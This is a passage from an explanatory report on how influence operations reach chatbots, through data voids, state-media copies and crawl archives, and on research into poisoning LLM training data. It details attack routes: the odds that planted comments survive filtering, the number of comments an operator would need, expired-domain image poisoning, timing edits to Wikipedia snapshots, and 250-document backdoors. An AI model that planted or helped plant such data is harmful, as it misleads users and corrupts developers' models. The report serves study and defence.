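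The timing of the tests also matters. Some of NewsGuard's stories were only weeks old when it tested them, while Alyukov and colleagues ran their prompts almost seven weeks after NewsGuard published its results. By then, a chatbot that searched for one of the same stories could find NewsGuard's debunking and the press coverage of it. The companies also had time to block the sites.

The choice of chatbots could have raised or lowered the figures. NewsGuard tested six that the other audit left out, including Perplexity and Meta AI, but did not publish results for individual products. Both samples also contain fewer independent answers than their totals suggest. The other audit's 416 answers came from 13 prompts asked 32 times each, and three of its four chatbots nearly always gave the same verdict when asked again. Testing 13 different claims might have changed the result considerably.

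### Audits of other Russian sources

In October 2025, the Institute for Strategic Dialogue ran a third audit with broader questions. *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025) covers 300 answers from ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek in five languages, on subjects such as NATO, peace talks and Ukrainian refugees. Eighteen percent of the answers cited a source attributed to the Russian state, but only two links in the study led to Pravda. Most of the state-attributed sources were outlets such as RT and Sputnik, or other sites that had reposted their material. ChatGPT, for instance, cited an RT article reposted on an Azerbaijani website when asked questions in Italian, Spanish and German.

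If chatbots cite RT directly, a network that copies RT adds little on these subjects. It could still get RT's content into answers where an assistant blocks RT's own address but not a copy.

This audit also measured the effect of wording. Russian state sources appeared in 11% of answers to neutral questions, 18% of answers to slanted ones and 24% of answers to requests for material supporting a fixed pro-Russian view. These percentages measure how often chatbots cited the sources, not how often they repeated falsehoods, but they support the idea that hostile prompts raised NewsGuard's figure.

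Audits from 2026 show that the wider problem has persisted, though they reveal little about Pravda. In July, Nilsson-Julien's Euronews article, *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet*, reported on a study by the British think tank Demos. The study examined claims from the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a fake human rights group founded by Yevgeny Prigozhin, the late leader of the Wagner mercenary group. The researchers asked five models in three languages about 50 of the foundation's claims, including one that Ukraine was putting the bodies of dead soldiers into meat products.

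In 16.6% of the answers, the model endorsed the claim, repeated it uncritically or treated the foundation's reports as a legitimate part of the debate. Another 30.9% discussed the subject without telling the user that the source was under sanctions, and 52% rejected or debunked the claim in some way. This measure is closer to NewsGuard's than to that of Alyukov and colleagues, because it counts treating the reports as a legitimate part of the debate as a success for the propagandists. The study also used some small or ageing models. OpenAI told Euronews that its one model in the test had been available only to developers and had since been retired.

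The foundation worked differently from Pravda. *AI Manipulation* (Miller, 2026), a summary by one of the study's authors, reports that the models cited the foundation's material through 437 different links, because a cluster of sites made one source look like many. On 98% of the pages the researchers checked, the site let AI crawlers extract unlimited text. This suggests that a smaller operation with well-prepared pages can get its material into chatbots' answers without publishing millions of articles.

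Reporters Without Borders, the press freedom organisation, found that most chatbots give users in the European Union access to content from openly Russian state media under EU sanctions, according to The Insider's *ChatGPT, Claude, and Grok bypass EU restrictions on Russian state propaganda* (2026). RT and Sputnik are large, long-established sites, so chatbots could pick up their content without any grooming.

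### Grooming and data voids

Alyukov and colleagues attribute the Pravda links in their audit to data voids, meaning that the assistants found Pravda when they searched for details that only Pravda had reported. The links appeared in 12.5% of answers to the prompts that matched obscure Pravda stories, in about 9% of answers to NewsGuard's prompts, and in none of the answers about the three well-known claims. The researchers argue that if grooming had worked, the links should have appeared in response to all kinds of prompts.

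This is good evidence against one kind of grooming, in which volume alone shifts a model's answers on every subject, and the two stray links in ISD's audit of broad questions support the same conclusion. It is much weaker evidence against another kind, in which an operator publishes enough pages to have one in almost every data void. If that strategy worked, links would appear mainly in response to narrow prompts, as the audit found.

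Alyukov and colleagues accept that someone can create a void and that a campaign could target one. They doubt that Pravda targets voids, because it copies whatever pro-Kremlin sources publish, whether or not the Western press has covered the subject, while an operator looking for voids would concentrate on niche stories. This is a fair argument about targeting, but a network that copies so indiscriminately will still fill some voids by accident.

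The two explanations can also both be true, since a data void explains why an assistant chose a page and grooming explains why somebody put it there. Riddle, which publishes analysis of Russian politics, argues along these lines that the data-void findings don't contradict the trend NewsGuard identified. An operation can create both the void and the pages that fill it by inventing an event, as the BBC reporter did with his hot dog contest. The effigy video may have worked this way, although NewsGuard describes that story as widely debunked, which would count against a void.

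*Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (October 2026) reports tests of Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large commissioned by the Global Disinformation Index. Claude repeated contested or false claims from Kremlin-aligned sites in 70% of 128 answers, and Mistral in 71%. Because the topics were chosen for being data voids, these rates describe the worst conditions, not what a typical user encounters. They show that newer models still have this weakness, but not who created the voids or how much of the material came from Pravda.

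Several comparisons would help to separate the explanations:

- **Removing the network.** Researchers could ask the same questions with Pravda's sites taken out of the search results. If the assistant then repeated the claim from RT or Telegram, Pravda had made little difference. If it corrected the claim or found nothing, Pravda had mattered.
- **Varying the number of copies.** If volume matters, assistants should repeat an obscure claim more often when Pravda has published it at fifty addresses than when it has published it at one. If only the void matters, one copy should do.
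- **Waiting for better coverage.** If a void is the cause, the errors should fade once reliable outlets cover the subject, even while the Pravda pages stay online.
- **Looking for original material.** Pravda articles on subjects that none of its usual sources had covered would suggest that the operators were choosing voids on purpose. Internal instructions, like those that leaked from the Social Design Agency, would be stronger evidence still.

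Neither NewsGuard nor Alyukov and colleagues made these comparisons. They also tested chatbots as the public used them, mostly with web search, so their results are little evidence of whether Pravda has influenced training. To test that, researchers would have to turn search off and check whether a model still repeated claims it could have learned only from the network. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) counted about 40,000 English-language Pravda pages in Common Crawl by November 2025, up from 37 a year earlier. Pages in that archive can be used for training, but they may never enter a model's training data.

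## Can planted text reach a model's training data?

Planted text can reach a model's training data, but most of it never does. Common Crawl archives web pages, and developers discard the great majority of them before training. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, by Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues at the University of Washington (2026), gives the most detailed estimate of how much gets through. They inserted simulated comments into archived pages and ran the pages through a real data pipeline. They estimate that an attempt to comment on a random page from the crawl has about a 0.13% chance of getting text into the training data.

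The research covers data poisoning, which means adding text to a model's training data or search sources to change its behaviour. It models the attacker on propaganda campaigns in which one operator runs a swarm of automated accounts and posts in as many places as possible. Unlike the Internet Research Agency's staff, this operator doesn't need to win anyone's trust, because the text only has to reach a crawler. But the operator has no access to the developer's code or data and doesn't know which pages the crawler will visit, so the method relies on volume.

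### From comment to corpus

Graf and colleagues used the pipeline behind Olmo 3, a family of language models whose developers at the Allen Institute for AI publish their data and tools. According to *Olmo 3* (2025), the developers started with 252.6 billion documents from 104 Common Crawl releases and cut them to 9.7 billion before choosing what to train on.

The Washington team sampled 181,857 pages from a December 2025 crawl and looked for comment sections. They replaced real comments in the saved pages with their own, which averaged 37.5 words, and counted how many pages still contained the planted text after each step.

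| Step | What happens | Share that passes | Share of all sampled pages left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Page | The page has a comment section | 3.4% | 3.4% |
| Crawl and text extraction | A program pulls the readable text out of the saved page and drops menus and other clutter | 71.9% | 2.4% |
| Rule-based filters | Rules remove blocked sites and pages that are too short, too long, too repetitive or full of symbols | 28.8% | 0.70% |
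| Language filter | A classifier keeps pages that are probably in English | 40.4% | 0.28% |
| Quality filter | A classifier scores how closely the page resembles examples of good text | 47.1% | 0.13% |

The three filters together let through 5.5% of the pages that reach them (0.288 × 0.404 × 0.471). The whole calculation is therefore:

Pr[inclusion] = Pr[page accepts comments] × Pr[text captured] × Pr[page passes filters]

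= 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%

The paper's introduction gives 0.15% instead, but the rates for the separate steps support the lower figure.

The filters assess whole pages, so whether a comment survives depends mostly on the page around it. When the researchers left the genuine comments in place, 7.2% of pages passed the filters, not much more than the 5.5% that passed with planted text. GPT-4.1 then rewrote planted comments over several rounds, using the filters' results as feedback, but this did not significantly improve survival. One generated comment claiming that gravity does not exist in Australia passed every filter, because the quality classifier measures how closely text resembles good writing and cannot check facts.

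Deduplication, which removes copies of the same text, made no difference in the simulation, but it may matter more in practice. The simulation used pages from one crawl, while Olmo 3's developers combined 104 crawls, in which the same page could appear many times. Removing duplicates cut their collection by 75%. When several copies were nearly identical, they kept the most recent. So if moderators delete a planted comment before a later crawl, the clean copy will probably replace the one with the comment. If nobody notices the comment, the copy they keep will still contain it. The developers also removed long passages that recurred across pages, which would catch some forms of mass posting.

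A page that gets through all of these steps may appear in the training data more than once. Olmo 3's developers repeated the web pages with the highest quality scores up to seven times, and any comments on those pages would have been repeated too.

### How many comments would it take?

Graf and colleagues compare their result with an earlier finding that about 250 poisoned documents can be enough to plant a backdoor, a learned behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger phrase is present. If 0.13% of attempts succeed, getting 250 documents into the corpus would take roughly 190,000 attempts (250 / 0.0013). They consider this feasible with automated posting.

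That number overstates the difficulty because it counts attempts on all crawled pages, including the 96.6% that had no comment section, where nobody would try to post. On pages that do accept comments, a comment has about a 4% chance of inclusion (0.719 × 0.055), so an operator would have to post only around 6,300 comments. But this assumes that the crawler visits every one of those pages while the comment is still up.

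The researchers also point out that 0.13% is more than Wikipedia's share of Olmo 3's data, which is 0.067% of documents. This comparison is rough. To reach 0.13%, an operator would have to comment on every page in the crawl that allows it. The 0.13% is also a share of crawled pages, while the 0.067% is a share of the documents left after filtering. And the comparison counts a page with one planted 37-word comment the same as an entire encyclopedia article. Still, it shows that someone who wants to influence a corpus need not concentrate on Wikipedia, where volunteers watch for bad edits.

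### What the estimate leaves out

For ethical reasons, the team posted test comments on their own copies of WordPress instead of live websites. WordPress runs 85% of the pages with comments. The team confirmed that the text appeared in the saved page and remained after extraction. But they used default settings that allowed anonymous comments, so the test doesn't cover the spam filters and human moderators on real sites. Those could stop a large share of automated comments, and the formula doesn't account for them.

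Many sites also require an account to comment. In a separate count of 372,883 pages with comment features, the researchers found that 84,429 (23%) let visitors post without one. If an operator could post only on such pages, the chance of inclusion for a random page would fall from 0.13% to about 0.03%. That would do little to protect the corpus, because a monthly Common Crawl release of about 2 billion pages would still contain some 15 million open to anonymous comments.

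Another pipeline might give a quite different figure. Li, Gardner and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Extractor*, ran the same web pages through three common text extraction programs and then applied identical filters. Of the pages that passed the filters, only 39% did so with more than one program. The makers of the widely used FineWeb corpus chose Trafilatura, an extraction program that can be set to leave out comments. The large AI companies mostly don't disclose which tools they use, so Graf and colleagues' rate can't be applied to ChatGPT or Gemini.

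Some developers now also use a language model to rewrite web text in cleaner prose before training. Graf and colleagues tested this with GPT-4o-mini on several kinds of planted text. Random characters survived in 1.2% of documents and trigger phrases in 6.7%, but ordinary claims that one company or product was better than another survived in 65.3%. Rewriting therefore works well against most backdoors, which need an exact trigger, but much less well against the kind of claim an influence operation would want to spread.

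### Why advertisements fail

Graf and colleagues found that advertisements don't work for planting text in training data, even though anyone can buy them and they appear on a huge number of pages. When a person opens a page, the browser runs a script that requests an advertisement from an advertising network. Common Crawl saves the page without running scripts, so its copy has an empty space where the advertisement would be. The researchers examined more than a million advertising slots in archived pages and found no text advertisements.

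They then loaded 10,000 of the pages in a full browser, as some other crawlers do. Most slots now filled, but 76% of them held a separate embedded page, whose contents the browser keeps apart from the main text. Another 5.6% contained readable text, but all of it was Google's automatic topic suggestions and stray code, and none came from an advertiser.

A comment is part of the page's own text, and whether a crawler collects it depends more on that than on whether human visitors would trust or even notice it.

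### Expired domains and Wikipedia snapshots

Before Graf and colleagues, most research on poisoned training data assumed that the attacker could already change the dataset. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes two ways an outsider could gain that ability.

One attack targeted image collections, whose makers often published only a list of web addresses and captions, so anyone who wanted the images had to download them from the original sites. Some of those sites' domain names had since expired, and whoever bought one could put a new picture at the old address. Everyone who downloaded the collection afterwards would get the new picture. For $60, an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M or COYO-700M, which each have hundreds of millions of images.

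Carlini and colleagues bought several expired domains from each collection and recorded the requests to see whether people still downloaded these collections. They counted more than 800 downloads in six months that an attacker could have poisoned. They also looked for signs of earlier poisoning by checking for domains that had changed both owner and content. The only match in one collection was a domain reseller showing advertisements, and another collection had no matches.

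The other method used Wikipedia. Developers train models on snapshots of the site, not the live pages. Wikipedia produces these snapshots on a published schedule and saves articles in a fixed order, and Carlini and colleagues showed that an outsider could predict to the minute when it would save a given article. Editors usually revert vandalism within minutes, but a false edit made just before the save would stay in the snapshot. Developers can keep using a snapshot for years. Olmo 3, released in late 2025, used Wikipedia text from March 2023.

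Both weaknesses have fairly simple remedies. A dataset's maintainers can publish a digital fingerprint of each file, which a changed image would no longer match. Six of the ten collections in the study adopted this. Wikipedia can randomise the order in which it saves articles or hold back recent edits until editors have had time to check them. Carlini and colleagues informed Wikipedia of the problem.

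Unlike the infiltrate-and-seed campaign, these methods don't require anyone to accept the planted material, even briefly. The expired-domain method also doesn't work on text from Common Crawl, which stores the pages themselves, so buying a domain today doesn't change the copy it archived last year.

### Do Reddit votes still decide what models read?

Votes on Reddit once directly determined which pages a model would learn from. In *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019) wanted to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, on pages that people had found worthwhile, but having people check the whole web would have cost too much. They instead collected the pages linked from Reddit posts with a karma score of at least 3. According to *WebText Background*, the documentation for OpenWebText2, an open imitation of that corpus, the links ran up to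 December 2017 and OpenAI left out Wikipedia.

Under that rule, a few fake accounts could have voted a page into the corpus. OpenAI published the rule only after collecting the links, so outsiders had little chance to exploit it for GPT-2.

Votes still affect data selection in some open pipelines, but less directly. *DataComp-LM* (2024), a project for comparing training datasets, built a quality filter by training a small classifier on 200,000 examples of good text and 200,000 ordinary web pages. Half of the good examples were synthetic instructions and answers. The other half were questions from r/explainlikeimfive, a forum where people ask for simple explanations, each paired with the answer that had the most karma. *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026) describes the same filter, and Olmo 3's developers trained their own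 classifier partly on material from that forum.

So Reddit users' past votes helped set the standard for good writing that these filters apply to the entire web. Upvoting a planted comment today doesn't get it into the corpus. To change a filter, an operator would have to alter many of the examples before the developers collected them, and even that would only change which writing styles score well.

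Votes on individual comments may matter more in fine-tuning. *KARMA* (2026) used the scores of about 400,000 Reddit comments to train a reward model, a program that rates a language model's answers during training. *LLUMI* (2026) used the top 2% of comments in mental health forums as examples of good replies and the bottom 15% as examples of bad ones. In a system like this, fake accounts that upvoted a planted comment could get it used as an example of a good reply. Both are research projects, and neither is evidence that a large AI company trains its assistants this way.

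Developers of open models have also trained on Reddit posts directly. The corpus behind the first *OLMo* (2024) included 377 million Reddit documents. Olmo 3's pretraining sources no longer list Reddit separately, but its developers used Reddit in a later stage of training. They selected forums on academic subjects and had GPT-4o-mini turn posts and comments into multiple-choice questions, which made up 5.9% of the text in that stage. If a false claim got through the rewriting, it could appear in the training data as the correct answer to a question.

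### What auditors found in Common Crawl

Graf and colleagues estimated what could happen, while DFRLab looked for material from real influence operations in Common Crawl and in the output of Llama 3.1 405B, a large model that Meta released for anyone to download. The DFRLab researchers gave the base model the opening sentence of an article and checked whether it produced the rest. A model that reproduces a long passage word for word has almost certainly trained on it.

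| Source | In Common Crawl | Result with Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|
| Pravda network, English site | 37 pages in November 2024, about 40,000 a year later | No meaningful test possible, because most of the articles are newer than the model's data |
| An RT article on supposed US biological laboratories in Ukraine | Archived at least 17 times in 2023 | Reproduced almost word for word |
| Doppelgänger, a long-running Russian operation | Nearly 10,000 pages from one of its sites in 2023 | Not reproduced |
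| Glassbridge, a network of sites run by Chinese PR firms | Articles archived as empty pages | Not reproduced |
| Press releases on Glassbridge sites | Archived with their text | Some reproduced almost word for word |

The number of Pravda pages in Common Crawl rose sharply, partly because the operators set up the site to allow crawlers and give them a full list of its pages. But the number of pages on the site grew much faster than the number in the archive, so the archive did not save all the new articles. Even 40,000 pages would be only 0.002% of a single monthly release. DFRLab expects these pages to skew future models on subjects that matter to Russian foreign policy, especially in languages with less training data. That is possible, but the audit establishes only that Pravda is in the archive. It provides no evidence of an effect on models because Llama's knowledge ended in December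 2023, when the network had published few of these articles.

The Doppelgänger result suggests that being in the archive isn't enough. Meta filters its data and may have removed the pages. But models mostly recite passages they have seen many times, so Llama could have trained on a Doppelgänger article once without being able to repeat it. A model's failure to recite an article is therefore weaker evidence about its training data than a successful recitation. The RT article's 17 archived copies probably explain why it was reproduced so precisely.

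Glassbridge failed because its articles, like advertisements, were loaded by a script, which Common Crawl doesn't run. The press releases on the same sites used ordinary text, and the model could reproduce one of them, a Chinese state broadcaster's announcement of a documentary about the Iraq War. It also gave the correct phone numbers and web addresses for some companies in other releases. None of the operators seems to have known what the crawler could read, and DFRLab concludes that the success of such efforts varies greatly and often depends on chance.

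### State media after filtering

Developers later discard much of the archive, so corpora they have already filtered are better evidence of what reaches training data. In *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) searched one such corpus, FineWeb, for state media and found 8.26 million English-language pages from Russian state outlets, about 200 times the number of English Pravda pages that DFRLab counted in the unfiltered archive. The total includes repeats, since FineWeb's makers removed duplicates only within each crawl, but all of these pages had passed the filters. Quality filters let through well-written articles from professional newsrooms, regardless of who controls the newsroom.

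English-language state media pages in FineWeb come from both government-controlled outlets and independent public broadcasters such as the BBC. The government-controlled share of these pages rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025. Most of the recent rise came from independent broadcasters starting to block crawlers while controlled outlets largely stayed open. Li and colleagues applied the 2025 classification of outlets to every year, but the 2022 classification gives a similar rise, from 33% to 82%. State media of both kinds made up only 0.19% of English pages in 2025. The share is far higher in some smaller languages, reaching 17.8% of Uyghur pages.

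RT and similar outlets publish openly, so their presence in a corpus does not result from infiltration. Chinese state material is a closer parallel to the social method, because other people have copied so much of it. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, compared the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open training corpus derived from Common Crawl, with about 730,000 news articles that the Chinese state had scripted or selected. They found long passages overlapping with those articles in 3.1 million documents, or 1.64% of the total, about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share ranged from 3% to 24%, depending on the name.

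Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news site. The rest were on other websites, whose owners or users had presumably copied the text, often without saying where it came from. They spread it as organic spreaders do on social media, but each copy also gave a crawler another chance to collect it. A developer who blocked every official Chinese outlet would still have collected most of the matching documents.

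Some of this text has very probably reached commercial models too. Waight and colleagues picked 20-word phrases distinctive of the state material and gave several widely used models the first ten words. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases correctly, at least as often as they completed common phrases from the Chinese web.

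## What does a model learn from planted text?

A few hundred planted documents can give a model a backdoor. Changing what it tells ordinary users seems to take more text, and in some experiments most of the change disappeared when researchers fine-tuned the model into an assistant. In public debate, people often confuse these results and conclude from the backdoor research that 250 forum posts could make ChatGPT recommend a supplement.

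Most influence operations have little use for a backdoor, because the people they want to reach have no reason to type the trigger phrase. A supplement seller or a propagandist needs to change the model's beliefs or preferences in a way that shows in its answers to ordinary questions. A model's "belief" here means only that it favours one answer over another.

### The 250-document backdoor

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. They planted 100, 250 or 500 documents in each model's training data. Each document contained some ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then several hundred random tokens (tokens are the words and word fragments that a model processes). They wanted the model to write gibberish after the trigger and behave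 normally otherwise.

One hundred planted documents did not install the backdoor, but 250 did at every model size. Larger models trained on more text, at about 20 tokens per parameter, so the same 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's tokens and only 0.00016% of the largest's. For this backdoor, at least, the larger corpus did not protect the larger models. Earlier research had assumed that an attacker needs to plant a fixed percentage of the corpus, which would require more planted text for larger models.

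The number of planted examples also mattered most in the team's other tests. In one, they resumed the training of a 6.9-billion-parameter model and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. The planted share ranged from 0.1% to 5%, but success depended mainly on how many planted examples the model had processed. In another, they fine-tuned a model to answer harmful requests when a trigger was present. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

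Adding clean data can still defeat an attack that is only just large enough. In *Homeopathic Learning* (2026), a model fine-tuned on 100,000 clean examples learned to answer in German when it saw a trigger if the data also included 500 poisoned examples, but not if it included 400. In a further test, adding clean examples weakened the effect of 500 poisoned ones, while 1,500 poisoned examples still worked among 400,000 clean ones.

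It is also unclear whether the 250-document backdoor would survive in a finished assistant. Souly and colleagues write that they did not assess whether such behaviour survives fine-tuning, although *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) credits them with showing that it does. They did find that further training on clean text slowly weakened the German backdoor.

Souly and colleagues' planted documents were also long, averaging 1,680 tokens. Graf and colleagues' simulated comments averaged only about 50, so 250 of the planted documents contain as much text as about 8,400 comments. The earlier estimate that an operator could plant a backdoor with about 190,000 attempts relies on the assumption that one short comment has the same effect as one of these long documents, which neither study tested.

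### Why a belief is harder to plant

A good trigger is a string that appears nowhere else in the corpus, so the same continuation follows it in every example. Adding another billion ordinary documents would provide no counterexamples, because none of them would contain the trigger.

A claim about a familiar subject has competition. If someone plants text saying that Boeing makes better aircraft than Airbus, the corpus already contains news reports, reviews and forum arguments about both companies, and a larger corpus will contain more of them. As a very rough approximation:

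Weight of the planted version ≈ planted documents / (planted documents + competing documents)

When 250 planted documents have no competition, as with a trigger, their weight is 100%. With 25,000 competing documents, their weight is about 1%, and it roughly halves if the corpus doubles and the number of competing documents doubles with it. If the subject is an obscure compound with only ten genuine pages, their weight is 96%.

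Experimental evidence suggests that relative frequency matters, though models don't simply count documents. In *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026), researchers gave models further training in which they varied only how often each of two competing names appeared with a keyword. In all nine runs, the model's later preference moved towards the name that had appeared more often. The size of the effect varied greatly, with an average slope about ten times as large for Ministral as for Llama.

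Coordinated falsehoods may also influence a model more than the same amount of accidental misinformation. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) points out that if half the answers to a question are right and the rest are split evenly among N different errors, a model that reproduces these frequencies gives the right answer a probability of 0.5 and each error only 0.5/N. A campaign that repeats one false version everywhere avoids this split.

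By this reasoning, an invented product name works a little like a trigger, because nothing else in the corpus contradicts the planted claims about it. But people would have to ask about the product by name. For a model to mention it when someone asks for the best supplement, the planted text would have to compete with everything else written about supplements.

### Preferences that survived fine-tuning, and some that didn't

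The first experiments on planting beliefs during pretraining date from 2024. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) trained models with 600 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, then fine-tuned them into chatbots. They tested one attack without a trigger and three backdoors, which made the model write gibberish, reveal its prompt or comply with harmful requests.

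In the attack without a trigger, the planted text favoured one side in 50 product comparisons and 50 factual ones. One false claim was that California is larger than Texas. The researchers then reworded the comparisons and checked whether the model gave the planted answer a higher probability than the alternative. After fine-tuning, models of every size still tended to favour the planted answers. One 7-billion-parameter model generated an explanation that Texas was slightly smaller than California, with made-up areas for both.

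Planted text made up 0.1% of the training data in these runs. The study is also known for a figure of 0.001%, but that applies only to the gibberish backdoor. Zhang, Rando and colleagues did not test beliefs at rates below 0.1%, but they split that 0.1% across 100 comparisons, so each comparison received only about 0.001% of the data on average, or a million tokens.

Graf and colleagues tested lower rates, with planted text making up 0.1%, 0.01% or 0.001% of a model's training tokens. They used three pairs of competitors (Citroën and Renault, Boeing and Airbus, and Pfizer and Moderna) and planted text about only one pair in each model. For each pair they wrote 60 short texts favouring one company, planted 40 of them repeatedly and kept the other 20 for testing. They trained models with between 65 million and 1.3 billion parameters, then fine-tuned them on ordinary assistant data.

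To measure preference, the researchers compared each test answer with a copy that swapped the company names, and recorded how often the model gave the planted side's version a higher probability. Models without planted text scored between 51% and 57%.

Planting text at the 0.001% rate raised the 1.3-billion-parameter base model's score by 11.2 percentage points. After fine-tuning, the model scored only 2.3 points higher than a clean model given the same fine-tuning, so about four-fifths of the shift had disappeared. Planting a hundred times as much text raised the base model's score by 19.0 points, but the difference after fine-tuning was only 2.6 points. With 20 test answers for each of three pairs, differences of two or three points could be noise.

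Most planted texts in these runs were labelled conversations between a user and an assistant, which a filter could easily detect. The researchers also tried text without labels, which looks more like an ordinary forum discussion and would blend in best there. At the highest rate, the unlabelled text moved the 1.3-billion-parameter base model by 18.2 points, but after fine-tuning the difference was -0.3 points, meaning no effect remained.

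Larger models generally kept less of the shift after fine-tuning. At the 0.1% rate, the smallest model kept about 40% of it and the two largest less than 15%. But Zhang, Rando and colleagues found that planted beliefs survived two kinds of fine-tuning in a model more than five times as large as Graf's largest. The two teams used different fine-tuning data, which may explain the disagreement. Neither tested anything close to the size of current commercial models, where planted preferences might disappear completely if Graf's trend continued.

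### From percentages to comments

The following arithmetic is not from Graf and colleagues, though it uses their figures. Their largest model trained on about 40 tokens per parameter, or 52 billion tokens. For the lowest rate, an operator would need:

52 billion × 0.001% = 520,000 tokens

520,000 / 50 tokens per comment ≈ 10,000 comments

10,000 / 0.0013 ≈ 7.7 million attempts

The last line uses the 0.13% inclusion estimate for a random crawled page. An operator who tried only pages with comment sections would need about 250,000 comments. Both figures assume that the developer trains on everything that passes the filters and that website owners remove none of the comments.

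A corpus of 52 billion tokens is tiny by commercial standards. What happens with trillions of tokens depends on whether a planted belief requires a certain share of the corpus or a certain number of comments:

| Training corpus | Comments needed if share matters | Attempts needed if share matters | Attempts needed if count matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52 billion tokens | 10,000 | 7.7 million | 7.7 million |
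| 1 trillion tokens | 200,000 | 150 million | 7.7 million |
| 10 trillion tokens | 2 million | 1.5 billion | 7.7 million |

If the effect of planted text depends on its share of the training data, planting one preference in a 10-trillion-token corpus would require commenting on about three-quarters of the pages with comment sections in a monthly Common Crawl release. It would be no harder than for a smaller corpus if the effect depends instead on the number of planted documents.

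Graf and colleagues' results allow a partial test, although they don't make this comparison themselves. Because they gave larger models more training text, some models received similar amounts of planted text at very different rates:

| Model size | Planted share | Planted tokens | Shift in base model | Shift after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 0.001% | 26,000 | 3.0 points | 1.8 points |
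| 65 million | 0.01% | 260,000 | 9.5 points | 5.5 points |
| 709 million | 0.001% | 280,000 | 11.1 points | 1.5 points |
| 65 million | 0.1% | 2.6 million | 18.6 points | 7.4 points |
| 709 million | 0.01% | 2.8 million | 17.6 points | 2.7 points |

In the base models, the shift depended more on the number of planted tokens than on their share of the training data. About 260,000 to 280,000 planted tokens moved both models by roughly 10 points, even though the share was ten times smaller in the larger model. At an equal share of 0.001%, one model shifted by 3.0 points and the other by 11.1. After fine-tuning, neither count nor share explains much of the shift, and the smaller model kept more of it at similar counts.

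For beliefs, the evidence suggests that the number of planted texts matters more than their share of the corpus, but it is much weaker than the evidence for backdoors. Model size and corpus size rose together, and larger models may learn more from each example, which could hide the effect of dilution. The planted texts may also have had little direct competition, since few web pages compare Citroën and Renault in the way the test answers did. The largest corpus had 52 billion tokens, so the same number of texts might not work in a corpus of trillions.

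Planting more documents also seems to bring diminishing returns. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026), researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 40 false facts and varied the number of documents about each. The measured belief rate rose from 8% with one document per fact to 28% with 100, but reached only 32% with 500. They did not vary the amount of clean text, so we can't tell from this result whether the planted documents' share of the training data matters. The most direct test for beliefs would keep the number of planted documents fixed while the corpus grew, as Souly and colleagues did for backdoors.

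Share clearly matters for the different aim of making a model worse in general, as the people behind Poison Fountain want to do. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted part of the training data and measured perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting ordinary text. The relative increase approximately followed a power law:

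Increase in perplexity ≈ C × (corrupted share)^a

C and a depended on the model's size and how long it had trained. Since the damage depends on planted text's share of the corpus, saboteurs would have to plant more of it as corpora grow.

### Beliefs from realistic text

Brand preferences are a convenient test, but influence operations usually spread claims about health, politics or recent events. Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested medical misinformation in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*. A review, *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, reports that after the researchers made 0.001% of a model's training data false, its harmful responses to adversarial prompts rose by 4.8%. The model's scores on standard language benchmarks did not change, so a developer who relied on them would not have noticed the problem.

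This 0.001% is the same rate as in the gibberish and brand experiments, but the three figures describe different things. Alber and colleagues had clinicians judge passages from the models without knowing which model had written each one. These passages are closer to what a patient would read than a comparison of two fixed answers. However, the prompts were adversarial, so the result is a poor guide to how often ordinary patients would receive harmful advice.

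According to the study's supplementary material, the most common medical terms in The Pile, a widely used training corpus, include those related to depression, strokes and blood pressure, while the rarest include the names of specific medicines. If competing text protects a model, a false claim about a rarely mentioned medicine should be easier to plant than one about blood pressure.

Waight and colleagues continued the pretraining of Llama-2-13b, an older Meta model, on news that the Chinese state had scripted or selected. With as few as 6,400 documents, the model's answers in Chinese were more pro-government than the original model's nearly 80% of the time. The effect carried over to other languages, most strongly to those with similar writing systems. The documents were ordinary news articles with no trigger, so natural prose can shift a model's political answers. But the researchers trained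 the model on them in a concentrated batch after its main training, so they weren't diluted among trillions of other tokens.

Waight and colleagues also looked for the same influence in commercial models. Nine annotators compared answers to questions about China's leaders and institutions, without knowing the original language, and rated the Chinese answer as more favourable than the English one in 75.3% of cases. Across 37 countries, models were also more favourable to governments in the languages of countries with less media freedom. These findings are correlational, and people who write in Chinese may differ from English writers for reasons other than state media. Combined with the training experiment, though, they are the best evidence that text from outside a company has already shifted its models' political answers. A covert campaign would have trouble matching the output of these state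 media, which have published openly and in huge quantities for years.

### When the story outlasts the number

A model can also learn a planted story but not its details. Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, trained a model on real Facebook posts about Australia's 2019–20 bushfires. The posts claimed that police had arrested more than 180 people for arson in New South Wales. In fact, police had taken legal action against 183 people and charged 24 of them with deliberately lighting fires.

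The researchers trained other copies on corrected versions of the posts or on neutral text, then asked every copy for summaries, opinions and public briefings about the fires. Arson arrests came up in 15 of 36 answers from the copies trained on the false posts, 3 of 36 from those trained on the corrected posts, and 1 of 36 from those trained on neutral text. Arson did not appear in most of the prompts, so the models were producing the claim unprompted.

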